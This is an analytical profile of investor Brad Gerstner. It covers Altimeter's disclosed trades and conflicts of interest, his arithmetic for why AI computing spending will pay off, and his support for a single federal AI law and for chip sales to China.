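# Brad Gerstner on AI investment, US AI policy and competing with China

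## Brad Gerstner, his podcast and his fund's AI holdings

Brad Gerstner is an American technology investor. He founded Altimeter Capital, a firm that buys both listed shares and stakes in private companies, and co-founded BG2, a podcast about technology and markets, with the venture capitalist Bill Gurley. He argues that current spending on AI computing will earn a return and that attempts to keep advanced AI from China will fail. He also argues that the United States should have one national set of AI rules instead of differing state laws, and that ordinary citizens should benefit from the growth by owning shares. Altimeter has large investments in companies that stand to gain if people accept these arguments, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. His holdings and the timing of his trades therefore affect how much weight his public statements deserve.

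### Career

Gerstner grew up in Indiana. He told the investor Elad Gil in November 2023, in *Altimeter's Brad Gerstner on Macro, Tech and Startups*, that he decided he wanted to work in technology when he saw the Netscape web browser in 1996, while in law school. He practiced law, served as Indiana's deputy secretary of state (according to his Milken Institute biography) and earned an MBA at Harvard. In 1999 he joined David Fialkow and Joel Cutler, who were setting up a venture firm in Boston, and helped them build a company that supplied booking systems for hotels, cruises and package holidays. They sold it to the media executive Barry Diller in 2001. Gerstner started two more companies and learned the hedge fund business under Paul Reeder of PAR Capital.

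Gerstner says he started Altimeter on November 1, 2008, during the financial crisis; WhaleWisdom's *ALTIMETER CAPITAL MANAGEMENT, LP*, a profile based on regulatory filings, gives October. The firm began with less than $5 million. Gerstner says its assets peaked above $21 billion in 2021 and were a little over $10 billion in late 2023, split about equally between funds for listed shares and private companies. He told Gil that working in both markets gave the firm an information advantage, since relationships with private companies help his team judge "whether or not we should be buying or selling Nvidia." He has since taken up public causes, including the 2025 law that created Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children.

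### BG2

BG2 takes its name from the initials of its two founders. It was new in early 2024. In *BG2Pod*, a blog post of February 11 that year, Torstensson (2024) counted two episodes. The show's listing at BG2Pod includes a chapter titled "Two Years of BG2" in the October 14, 2025 episode, which would put the start around October 2023. The founders may have been counting from their first plans, or rounding.

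Gurley, a former partner at the venture firm Benchmark, has stepped back from his original role to write a book, which the October 2025 episode covers in a chapter. The show still carries both names, but when it covered the SpaceX share offering in June 2026, Gerstner hosted with Clark Tang, an Altimeter partner, and two guests from the investment firm Atreides Management, according to The Transcript Desk's *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*. One of those guests was Gavin Baker. Opinions aired on BG2 are therefore not necessarily Gerstner's, and since late 2025 they are less often Gurley's.

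The podcast is important because of its guests. According to BG2Pod's episode list, Gerstner and Tang interviewed Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in 2025, and another Altimeter partner questioned OpenAI staff about selling to businesses. On October 31, 2025, in an episode listed by StationLM, Gerstner spoke with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and pressed Altman on how OpenAI would pay for its computing. Altimeter held 7,644,898 Nvidia shares at the end of September 2025, according to WhaleWisdom. Many newspapers would keep a reporter with such a stake off the story. A shareholder has his own reasons to ask hard questions about money, but less reason to publicize a damaging answer.

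Altimeter discloses the conflict in the show's disclaimer, which BG2Pod reproduces. The firm warns that its investments may give executives an incentive to speak well of it. It also reserves the right to trade in ways "consistent and/or inconsistent with the views expressed herein," so listeners cannot assume that Gerstner still owns investments he previously praised.

### What the filings show

Most public knowledge of Altimeter's portfolio comes from its 13F filings, the quarterly disclosures that US law requires of large fund managers. A 13F shows the US-listed shares and some options that a manager held on the last day of the quarter, and must be filed within 45 days. Altimeter reported its September 30, 2026 positions on November 16, and the filing doesn't show anything it bought or sold in between. The form also leaves out short positions (bets against a share made by borrowing and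 selling it), cash and most foreign holdings, according to Agent402's *Altimeter Capital Management 13F holdings*, which reproduces the September filing.

13F filings leave out private companies, which is a large omission for Altimeter. The firm's registration with the regulator listed total assets of $18.75 billion in the April 2026 rosters, according to Equibles' *Altimeter Capital Management, LP*. Its 13F for March 31 totaled $5.7 billion. The difference is only a rough guide to the size of the private portfolio, because the two figures have different dates and the regulatory total can include money that clients have promised but not yet paid in.

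Altimeter's private holdings include its two most valuable stakes in frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic (2025) named Altimeter among the significant investors in its September 2025 funding round, which valued the company at $183 billion. On May 28, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Altimeter was one of four firms leading a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion. Gerstner has said that Altimeter is also heavily invested in OpenAI. None of these stakes could appear in a 13F while the companies were private.

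A new line in a 13F can mislead for the same reason. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns an AI business, went public in June 2026, and Altimeter's filing for June 30 listed $303.5 million of SpaceX stock. The filing does not show whether Altimeter bought the shares in the offering or had held them for years.

### The trades of 2026

In the first quarter of 2026 Altimeter sold all 519,290 of its shares in Alphabet, Google's parent. It opened positions in the chip designer Arm, worth about $260 million, and in Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. South (2026), in *Billionaire Brad Gerstner Dumped All of His Alphabet Then Bought 2 Stocks*, read the sale as a judgment on Alphabet's share price and on its plan to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects that year. That judgment would fit poorly with Gerstner's argument that such spending pays off. But the fund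 seems more likely to be trading Alphabet's shares than acting on a settled view of them. It had also sold all its shares in early 2025 and bought back in that autumn, and it bought a small stake of 175,180 shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to HoldingsIntel's *Position history for Altimeter Capital Management, LP's holdings in ALPHABET INC*.

Altimeter moved heavily into chips in the second quarter, when its listed holdings rose from $5.7 billion to $9.8 billion. HoldingsIntel's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP* shows new positions in Qualcomm, Micron and three makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, including Applied Materials. The AI chipmaker Cerebras entered the list at $1.6 billion. Nvidia was the largest disclosed holding on June 30, at $1.9 billion.

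Some of these positions lasted only one quarter. By September 30, Altimeter had sold all its shares of Qualcomm and Applied Materials and bought Tesla for the first time, acquiring 1,915,440 shares worth $680 million, according to Beren (2026) in *Billionaire Brad Gerstner's Altimeter Opened a $680 Million Tesla Stake*. Beren reported that Gerstner has not publicly explained the Tesla purchase.

| Holding | Shares, June 30, 2026 | Shares, September 30, 2026 | Value, September 30 |
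|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.4 million | 10.0 million | $2.29 billion |
| Meta | 1.4 million | 1.7 million | $1.23 billion |
| Cerebras | 7.2 million | 6.0 million | $1.01 billion |
| Tesla | none | 1.9 million | $680 million |
| TSMC (chip manufacturer) | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | $654 million |
| Qualcomm | 1.9 million | none | none |
| Applied Materials | 0.26 million | none | none |

Altimeter also bought a put option on the VanEck Semiconductor ETF, a fund of chip shares. A put gains value when the price of the underlying asset falls. The filing lists the position at $512 million, which is the value of the ETF shares the option covers. It does not show what Altimeter paid for the option, the price at which it starts to pay out or when it expires. Altimeter's stakes in Nvidia, Cerebras and TSMC were worth about $3.95 billion on the same day, nearly eight times as much. On those figures,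 the put was insurance against a fall in chip shares, but Altimeter's fund as a whole would still have lost money in one.

### The order for Anthropic shares

On November 16, 2026, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Gerstner said on CNBC that Altimeter aimed to invest $5 billion in the offering. That was five times more than he had ever put into an initial public offering (IPO), according to International Business Times' *Altimeter Plans $5 Billion Anthropic IPO Investment* (2026). He called Anthropic "a cornerstone compounder for a long time," meaning a core holding whose value grows year after year. In the same week, he likened AI's position to Google's in 2005, according to Lange's *Brad Gerstner Says AI Is at Its 'Google 2005' Moment* (2026).

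Altimeter may have received far less Anthropic stock than the $5 billion it ordered. Coverage of the offering reports the order but not the allocation. At an event that week, Gerstner put demand at 10 to 20 times the shares on offer, according to *超级IPO，遭疯抢* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. If the banks had cut every order in the same proportion, Altimeter would have received $250 million to $500 million of stock. Banks do not allocate shares that evenly, and a large investor that already backs the company might do better. Investors who expect a cut also tend to ask for more than they want. Altimeter's next 13F, for December 31, should list its Anthropic shares in mid-February 2027, though it may not separate stock bought in the offering from stock acquired in the private rounds.

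Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, at $83 a share. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. At that close, whatever Altimeter received was worth 17% more than at the IPO price.

Gerstner had mixed financial incentives when he praised the company beforehand. Altimeter, which helped lead the May round, both owned shares and was about to buy more. Enthusiasm on television could raise the value of the shares it held, but also the price of those it was about to buy. Which effect mattered more depends on the size of its earlier stake and of its allocation.

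### The letter to Nvidia's board

Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, 2026, during an investigation by the company's board. The next day Gerstner posted a letter to the board on X, which Baker of Atreides also signed. They asked the board to follow a "slow, measured, and deliberate process" in choosing a successor and to keep open "the potential return of Jensen Huang," according to a CNBC report that Ya Libnan republished as *Nvidia board urged to consider 'potential return of Jensen Huang'* (2026). They expressed confidence in the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, and argued that Huang had earned the right not to be replaced before the facts were known. Gerstner had also written an open letter in 2022, urging Meta to cut its costs.

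The letter did not ask for immediate reinstatement. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Investors Urge Deliberate CEO Search, Keep Huang Return Open* (2026) notes that Baker, in a separate post, supported a petition that did. That demand should not be attributed to Gerstner. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23.

Both men identified themselves as shareholders. According to news reports citing the June filings, Altimeter held 9,413,589 shares and Atreides held 1,249,291, together worth about $2.13 billion. Yet three days after posting the letter, Gerstner said on CNBC that he had cut Nvidia from a large position to a small one during the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s summary, *Brad Gerstner trims NVIDIA and bets $5 billion on Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

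Altimeter's disclosed Nvidia stake, however, grew by 31% in the year through September 2026. Its filings list 7.6 million shares on September 30, 2025, 9.4 million on June 30, 2026 and 10.0 million on September 30, 2026. It filed the last figure on the day Gerstner spoke.

Several explanations are possible. Altimeter may have sold most of the stake in the six and a half weeks after September 30, though that fits poorly with the summary's description of a reduction "across the year." It may have offset the shares with short positions or private contracts that a 13F omits. Gerstner may have meant Nvidia's share of all the firm's holdings, which would shrink as the value of the Anthropic stake rose, or the summary may have compressed what he said. The December filing will test the first explanation but probably not the others.

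The answer also affects how to interpret the letter. If Altimeter held ten million shares, more than $2 billion of its money depended on investors' confidence in Nvidia's leadership. Gerstner had much less to gain from defending an executive he admired if the position was small, and in that case the news reports that cited the June figure overstated his stake.

### Is he talking his book?

Investors "talk their book" when they publicly promote views that would raise the value of their own investments. It is natural to suspect Gerstner of this because he praises companies he has invested in and interviews the people who run them.

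Gerstner's first defense is that he discloses his holdings. At the November event, he named OpenAI and Anthropic as the two main ways to invest in AI models and added that Altimeter was heavily invested in both, 财联社 reported. Disclosure is better than silence, and it lets his audience discount what he says, but they can't tell by how much, especially when the stakes are private and their size is unknown.

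The other defense is that a sincere believer would own a large stake. A fund manager who expected Anthropic to grow for a decade and did not buy it would be failing his clients. That seems right, so praising a company while owning its shares proves very little, because a sincere believer and a promoter would both do it.

The order in which Gerstner spoke and traded is more informative. A promoter talks up a share, then sells to the people he has persuaded. On May 4, 2026, Gerstner predicted on CNBC that Nvidia would be the first company worth $10 trillion, according to Podcast Digest's *CNBC Scott Wapner with Brad Gerstner at Milken Global* (2026), a machine-written summary of the broadcast. Altimeter's Nvidia holding grew between the end of March and the end of June, and had grown again by the end of September, so until then he was backing the forecast with his clients' money. If he then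 sold most of the stake in October, the people who had heard the forecast learned of the sale only when he chose to mention it in November, and would otherwise have had to wait for the February filing.

Statements that hurt his own holdings would also count in Gerstner's favor, and he may have made one on the November broadcast. He said that Nvidia's business looked secure for six quarters, but he raised the possibility that customers were becoming less dependent on CUDA, the software that ties developers to its chips. An investor with ten million shares had good reason to keep that doubt to himself, unlike one who had already sold and might still have held a put on chip shares. The remark is therefore good evidence of candor only if Altimeter still owned the stock, which his other statement that day put in doubt.

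The most useful comparison would be between what he says about a company when he owns it and when he does not. Altimeter has sold out of Alphabet twice since the start of 2025 and bought back in both times. If his opinion of Google's AI prospects rose and fell with the holding, the suspicion would be stronger. Nvidia may now offer another comparison. He has defended its sales to China as good national policy, and if his stake really is small, he has much less money depending on that argument than he did a year ago.

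## His case that spending on AI computing will pay off

Gerstner has also urged a technology company to spend less. On October 24, 2022, he published an open letter, "Time to Get Fit," to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its board. He wrote that Meta had "drifted into the land of excess" and lost investors' confidence as its spending rose, according to Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*. Meta's workforce had grown from 25,000 to 85,000 in four years, and Gerstner argued that the cost of capital had "radically changed" since then, according to Tech.co's *Meta Investor Slams Zuckerberg, Pushes to Reduce Staff Costs by 20%*.

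He asked Meta to cut staff by at least 20% and to halve its yearly investment in the metaverse, its virtual-reality project, to $5 billion. He also wanted it to cut annual capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) by at least $5 billion, to $25 billion. He argued that these changes could double Meta's annual free cash flow to $40 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs* (2022).

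Meta did much of this. It announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023. Its capex fell from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023, and its free cash flow reached $43 billion. It ignored the advice on the metaverse, where its losses grew to $16 billion. Altimeter owned only about 0.1% of the company, and Meta had already frozen hiring, so the letter probably had little influence.

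Meta then turned to AI, and for 2026 it planned capex of about $145 billion, almost six times what Gerstner had recommended. He now praises the company, and on CNBC on September 24, 2026, he called its Muse agent Meta's next tenfold opportunity, according to Moadel (2026), in *Meta's Loudest AI Bull Just Cut His Own Stock Exposure*. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had risen from a little over 4% when he wrote the letter to 5.1% the day before the broadcast. In 2022 he had responded to higher rates by asking Meta to spend less, but in 2026 he reduced Altimeter's exposure to the market instead. His response changed because he expects customers to pay for AI computing.

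### From tokens to rent

A language model reads and produces text in small units called tokens. Processing each token takes computing, and business customers often pay by the token. As people use models more, and for longer tasks, the companies that run them need more chips for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Hyperscalers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon buy the chips, install them in very large data centers and rent out the computing. Frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest renters. If the labs don't earn enough from their customers to pay the rent, the hyperscalers will eventually stop building data centers.

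Gerstner made this case in September 2026 at the All-In Summit, the All-In podcast's conference, according to 许's *AI交易”还能继续吗？*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. As evidence of demand, he said AI models would produce 47 quadrillion inference tokens that year. He also said the median business customer was spending about 17 times as much on AI as 18 months earlier, and the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had grown fortyfold in eight months.

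He also recalled Jensen Huang's 2024 forecast on BG2 that inference would grow a billionfold, and said AI agents were proving it right. Inference has grown, but far less than a billionfold. Google alone processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024, by its own count, so 47 quadrillion a year is at most about a four-hundredfold rise. Newer models may use more computing per token, but nowhere near the two million times more needed to make up the difference.

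Chip sales have still grown quickly. Inference already made up more than 40% of Nvidia's revenue, according to the opening discussion of Huang's September 2025 return to BG2, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Lange reported that Nvidia's revenue reached $96.2 billion in the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, up 106% from a year earlier. Rival chips may cost less, but Gavin Baker argued on BG2 in June 2026 that a data center with a fixed supply of electricity earns the most from the chips that produce the most tokens per watt. He thinks that favors Nvidia as long as power is scarce.

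### The exchange with Sam Altman

The weak point in this reasoning is the labs' ability to pay, which Gerstner raised himself. In the BG2 episode of October 31, 2025, he asked Sam Altman how OpenAI could make $1.4 trillion in financial commitments with reported revenue of $13 billion a year. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied, as Ma (2025) reported in Fortune. Altman offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares if he wanted to sell, and said he would like to see people who bet against OpenAI lose money. When Gerstner suggested that revenue might reach $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman proposed 2027.

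Altman's irritation drew more attention than his forecast, and many listeners concluded that he had no answer. He gave a better answer on X six days later. He wrote that OpenAI expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) above $20 billion, and that the $1.4 trillion in commitments covered about eight years. Gerstner had compared that total with a single year's revenue. Spread evenly over eight years, the commitments came to $175 billion a year, still more than 13 times OpenAI's reported revenue.

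OpenAI's revenue has since risen to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is a pace of $40 billion a year. By the spring of 2026, press reports put its computing commitments at about $600 billion, which is lower than before but may cover fewer years. The Wall Street Journal reported at about the same time that OpenAI had missed its 2025 revenue target for ChatGPT. Altman's $100 billion in 2027 is two and a half times the latest pace. That is possible, since revenue grew by nearly 50% in a single quarter, but the original question remains open.

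Anthropic now faces the same question. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), it reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, less than its annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. Its revenue therefore has to keep growing to cover computing. Some of the contracts require payment even if Anthropic uses less capacity than it ordered. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, noted Anthropic's warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply.

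### The summit arithmetic

At the All-In Summit, Gerstner applied the question he had asked Altman to the whole industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX together had about $100 billion of annualized revenue, he said, and needed at least $180 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2026 to justify the market's expectations. The total would then have to rise to $450 billion, $800 billion and eventually almost $1 trillion to match the hyperscalers' spending. According to The Transcript Desk's June BG2 transcript, he gave similar figures: $200 billion at the end of 2026, $400 billion to $500 billion in 2027 and more than $1 trillion by 2029.

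Some of the summit figures need correcting. 许 gives Anthropic's monthly revenue as about $2 billion in January 2026, $4 billion in February and $11 billion in March. But Anthropic's revenue for the whole quarter was $4.73 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Gerstner was almost certainly describing how much annualized revenue the company added each month. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts annualized revenue at $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April, a rise of $11 billion.

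The correction matters because Gerstner called the labs' monthly figure the most important number in the market, and asked whether it would be $4 billion or $8 billion. The three companies had to add about $23 billion of annualized revenue a month between them to go from $100 billion to $180 billion in the three and a half months after the summit. If each added $8 billion a month, they would just reach $180 billion.

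By the end of October they were behind that pace. Anthropic's $81 billion and OpenAI's $40 billion add up to $121 billion, although OpenAI's figure is a third-quarter average and its October sales were probably higher. SpaceX's contribution appears to be small, since the other two already made up roughly $100 billion in September. SpaceX also rents computing to Anthropic, and including that rent in the total would count some money twice. Epoch AI, a research group, points out another distortion. When customers buy tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, but OpenAI counts only its share.

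Gerstner bases his longer forecast on the size of the market. He said that knowledge work, advertising, software code and business processes together formed the largest potential market in history, and that about 4% of it, or $1.2 trillion, would cover all current capital spending on AI. That implies a market of about $30 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy and a quarter of world output.

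$30 trillion is a plausible estimate of what the world pays for knowledge work. Workers receive about half of world output, or some $60 trillion, and knowledge workers are better paid than other workers. But a company that replaces paid work with AI expects to save money. If AI costs a third as much as the work it replaces, $1.2 trillion of AI revenue would have to replace $3.6 trillion of work, or 12% of the market rather than 4%. Competition between labs could push the price down further. AI can also earn money from work that nobody did before, which would make the revenue target easier to reach.

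It is also doubtful that $1.2 trillion would be enough. One guess on BG2 in June was that labs keep 60% to 70% of their revenue after paying for inference. Clark Tang of Altimeter suggested that about 35% of spending on computing went on training new models, which earned nothing yet. If labs keep 60% and Tang's figure is right, they spend about 62 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. Revenue of $1.2 trillion would then pay for about $740 billion of computing a year, close to the $725 billion of capex that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned for 2026.

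Gerstner expects much more capex than that. He said in June that the 2027 total was probably closer to $1.5 trillion than to Morgan Stanley's forecast of $1.1 trillion. To support $1.5 trillion of capex every year, labs with those costs would need about $2.4 trillion of revenue, or 8% of his market. Hyperscalers use part of the computing for their own products, which lowers the revenue labs need, but they also have to pay for electricity and want a profit, which raises it.

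### Whether it is a bubble

Gerstner argues that AI shares are not in a bubble like that of 2000, because profits have risen faster than share prices. He told the summit that company earnings had grown about 26% in 2026 while the Nasdaq and S&P 500 had become cheaper relative to earnings. Nvidia traded at about 14 times its expected profits for the following year. He acknowledged that the gains were narrow, with semiconductor companies contributing about 70% of the Nasdaq's rise.

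A low price relative to earnings is weaker evidence for a chipmaker than for most companies. Gerstner said that hyperscalers' capex turns almost dollar for dollar into their suppliers' free cash flow. Nvidia's profits are therefore high because spending is high, and would fall if spending fell. By November 16, after Huang's resignation, Nvidia's shares had dropped 29% in a month despite their modest valuation.

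His other reason is that computing is in short supply. The labs want more than they can get, whereas in the speculative building booms that worry investors, capacity goes unused. Tang said in June that the yearly revenue from a gigawatt of computing had risen since January from about $20 billion at best to $30 billion or more. Gerstner says the shortage has given labs "accidental profitability," because they could not find enough computing to buy. But this also weakens his case, because if labs make profits only when they can't spend as much as they want, the profits may disappear when the new data centers open.

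Critics also object that suppliers are paying their own customers. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to invest $26 billion in Anthropic's share offering, and Anthropic buys computing from three of them, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. That investment equals more than a third of Anthropic's computing commitments for the next year. Gerstner answers that millions of businesses and consumers have independently chosen to pay for AI. Anthropic's filing supports his answer, as more than 11,900 customers had each generated at least $100,000 of revenue over the previous twelve months. The filing would be stronger evidence if it also showed how many of those customers were startups spending investors' money.

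The investor Chamath Palihapitiya doubts that those customers get their money's worth. Gerstner described his friend's concern as "token maxing," or using tokens without a return, and conceded that Altimeter itself did not spend every dollar well. But he thinks it unlikely that so many buyers are making the same mistake. They could make it for a year or two, while managers experiment and fear falling behind, so renewals at full price will be better evidence of value than first purchases.

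Chips also lose value quickly. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that hyperscalers overstate their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. A company that spends $60 billion on chips records a cost of $10 billion a year over six years, but $20 billion a year over three. The best reply is that old chips still earn good rents. Baker said in June that one of Gerstner's colleagues had calculated a 55% annual return on Colossus 1, a data center that opened in 2024 and now belongs to SpaceX. Altimeter and Atreides both own SpaceX shares. The return also depends on rents from a time of shortage, so it is weak evidence of what the same chips will earn once supply catches up.

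Gerstner takes interest rates more seriously than the other objections. He warned at the summit that higher rates would make data centers harder to finance, and that share prices would come under pressure if the ten-year yield reached 5.5%, since investors could then earn a good return without the risk of shares. In the September CNBC interview he said that $1.5 trillion of annual capital spending "has to be paid for," according to Moadel. Companies that build data centers with borrowed money would suffer before Microsoft or Google, which can pay for much of their construction from profits. But Gerstner said in June that the largest companies' free cash flow had fallen about 80% in a few years.

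### Limits on electricity

Gerstner is more cautious than some forecasters about how quickly the industry can build. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that the world would add 43 gigawatts of AI computing in 2027, more than the existing US total. Gerstner told the summit that about 25 gigawatts was more realistic, citing permits, queues for grid connections, sold-out equipment and a shortage of skilled workers.

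His lower figure is consistent with his other numbers. A gigawatt of AI data center costs roughly $50 billion to $60 billion to build and equip, so 25 gigawatts would cost $1.25 trillion to $1.5 trillion, in line with his capex forecast. He expects Anthropic and OpenAI to receive about half of the new capacity, or 12.5 gigawatts. He estimated that four or five more gigawatts could bring Anthropic another $100 billion of revenue, or $20 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the two labs' share would produce $250 billion to $310 billion, enough to raise their revenue from $200 billion to the $450 billion in his forecast.

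The calculation assumes that new capacity earns as much per gigawatt as existing capacity. If revenue per gigawatt fell by half as supply grew, the same construction would add only $125 billion to $155 billion in revenue, and the labs would miss his target by about $100 billion or more. Slow construction helps the owners of existing data centers by keeping rents high, but it also limits how much revenue the labs can add.

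### His predictions so far

Gerstner has made several forecasts that can be checked against later figures, though most have not yet come due. In April 2026 he said that Anthropic's annualized revenue, then $30 billion, could "easily" triple and might reach $100 billion by the end of the year, according to Malik's *Altimeter’s Brad Gerstner Says Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Could Triple In 2026* (2026). Parameter gave his range as $80 billion to $100 billion. Podcast Digest's summary of his $10 trillion forecast for Nvidia gave no deadline.

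| Date | Prediction | Evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2022 | Spending cuts could double Meta's free cash flow to $40 billion | $43 billion in 2023, with help from 16% revenue growth | Right |
| April 11, 2026 | Anthropic's annualized revenue could reach $80–100 billion by the end of 2026 | $81 billion on October 31 | Right at the low end; tripling to $90 billion undecided |
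| May 4, 2026 | Nvidia will be the first company worth $10 trillion | About $3.8 trillion on November 16 | Undecided |
| June 11, 2026 | AI capex in 2027 will be closer to $1.5 trillion than $1.1 trillion | Full-year figures due in early 2028 | Undecided |
| September 2026 | The world will add about 25 gigawatts of AI computing in 2027, not 43 | Construction still to come | Undecided |

The table omits the $180 billion of lab revenue because Gerstner didn't present it as a forecast, but as what the labs would need for the market's expectations to make sense. To reach it without SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI would together have to add almost $30 billion of annualized revenue in both November and December. Investors had already marked down AI shares in the summer, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion instead of the $75 billion they had expected. Gerstner told the summit that he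 might buy more shares if the labs' monthly figures stayed high and long-term interest rates eased, but that he otherwise reserved the right to sell.

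## His views on AI regulation and competition with China

At the All-In Summit in September 2026, Gerstner listed regulation, electricity and interest rates as risks to the growth of AI. 许 reported that Gerstner expected policymaking to stay chaotic but settle between the extremes. Gerstner also warned that AI shares could fall if regulators disrupted the frontier labs' plans to go public. He tends to judge a rule by whether it slows American companies, because he believes China will not slow down. His support for a single national AI law and his defense of chip sales to China both follow from that belief.

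### The case for one national standard

Under federal preemption, a law passed by Congress can override state laws on the same subject. Supporters of preemption complain that AI companies face a "patchwork" of differing state rules. Gerstner discussed the problem with Altman and Nadella on October 31, 2025, in BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*. Both guests criticized Colorado's AI law, which requires developers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as a hiring program that unfairly rejects older applicants. Altman said he did not know how OpenAI was supposed to comply. Nadella thought Microsoft and OpenAI would cope but startups would struggle.

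A week later, in All-In Podcast's *Does OpenAI Need a Bailout?*, Gerstner said Republican members of Congress had told him they were afraid even to mention AI because it hurt their popularity. He blamed "doomers" for persuading Americans that AI was causing layoffs and raising electricity bills, both of which he called "false narratives." He thought public opinion also explained Republican governors' resistance to AI. He said China was "not going to slow down," so slowing down in the US would be an "own goal."

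The claim about electricity bills has some basis. In 2025 the independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, attributed $9.3 billion of one year's capacity costs to data centers. Utilities pass such costs on to their customers.

Chamath Palihapitiya and David Sacks made the legal case for preemption in that episode. Sacks, an investor and All-In host who was then President Trump's AI adviser, objected to making companies report safety incidents to 50 states with different definitions and deadlines. He also said Democratic states would use discrimination rules to build their politics into AI models, and that Republicans should "let Donald Trump write these rules." Gerstner limited his own arguments to public opinion and China.

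Attempts to preempt state AI laws have so far failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. PBS reported that in November Trump called for "one federal standard" and warned that China would otherwise "easily catch us." In December he signed an executive order against state AI laws, which was the subject of an episode of Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*. An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue states or withhold money from them, but it cannot repeal a state law.

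In 2026 the White House proposed a framework that combined broad preemption with little federal policy of its own, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). A federal bill known as GAAIA followed in June. Hashim explained in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats had signaled strong opposition to the bill and that Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Sacks had urged Republicans to override state laws while they held a majority. A national law written by Democrats could replace the patchwork of state laws with stricter rules. That would give Gerstner the uniform rules he wants, but not the speed he hopes to gain from them.

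### How much the patchwork costs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, will require reports within 72 hours starting January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Starting in 2028, it will also require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

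These laws differ in the way Sacks complained about, but a company can meet both California's and New York's deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Differing definitions of an incident are harder to reconcile, though a business with revenue above $500 million can afford lawyers to do it. Most startups fall below New York's threshold, so Nadella's worry about them applies much more to Colorado's law, which covers ordinary business uses of AI, than to the laws on frontier models.

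Palihapitiya compared the patchwork to California's vehicle emission standards, which he said had forced carmakers to build one set of cars for California and another for the rest of the country. But federal law lets other states adopt California's standards, not write their own, so carmakers had to build two sets of cars rather than fifty. The show's host pointed out that the rules had helped clear California's smog, a benefit his comparison left out.

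Sacks weakened the cost argument himself when he predicted that AI companies would build their models to suit the rules of the large Democratic states, and that Republican states would get the same models. If so, the companies would in practice follow one set of rules nationwide, and his real objection is to who writes them. That objection is serious, since voters in Texas have no say in California's laws, but it isn't evidence that 50 sets of rules are slowing anyone down.

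States can also try different rules and learn from the results. Other legislatures can wait to see whether Illinois' audits find real problems before adopting similar ones. Colorado's experience supports both sides. The state delayed its law until June 30, 2026, amid criticism that its requirements were vague. The Colorado Sun reported that Governor Jared Polis favored a national law but thought one was three to four years away. Colorado could postpone a flawed law without Congress, but companies still spent two years preparing for a law that the governor wanted to replace.

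### Agreement and disagreement with Trump

Gerstner supports most of the Trump administration's AI policy. In the November 2025 All-In Podcast episode, he praised the administration's work to speed up permits and power supply, and credited Energy Secretary Chris Wright, among others. He said China had 100 nuclear plants under construction while Americans had been "sitting on our hands." The true number was about 30, although China has plans for many more.

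He also backed Sacks's refusal to bail out AI companies. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had suggested that the government might "backstop" loans for data centers, then withdrew the remark. Gerstner said she had chosen the wrong word, and that OpenAI wanted the government to help the industry build faster, not to lend it money. Trump later thanked Gerstner by name in the 2026 State of the Union address for his work on Trump Accounts, according to Lobstercast's *Trump Accounts dominate as Gerstner touts a July 4 launch* (2026).

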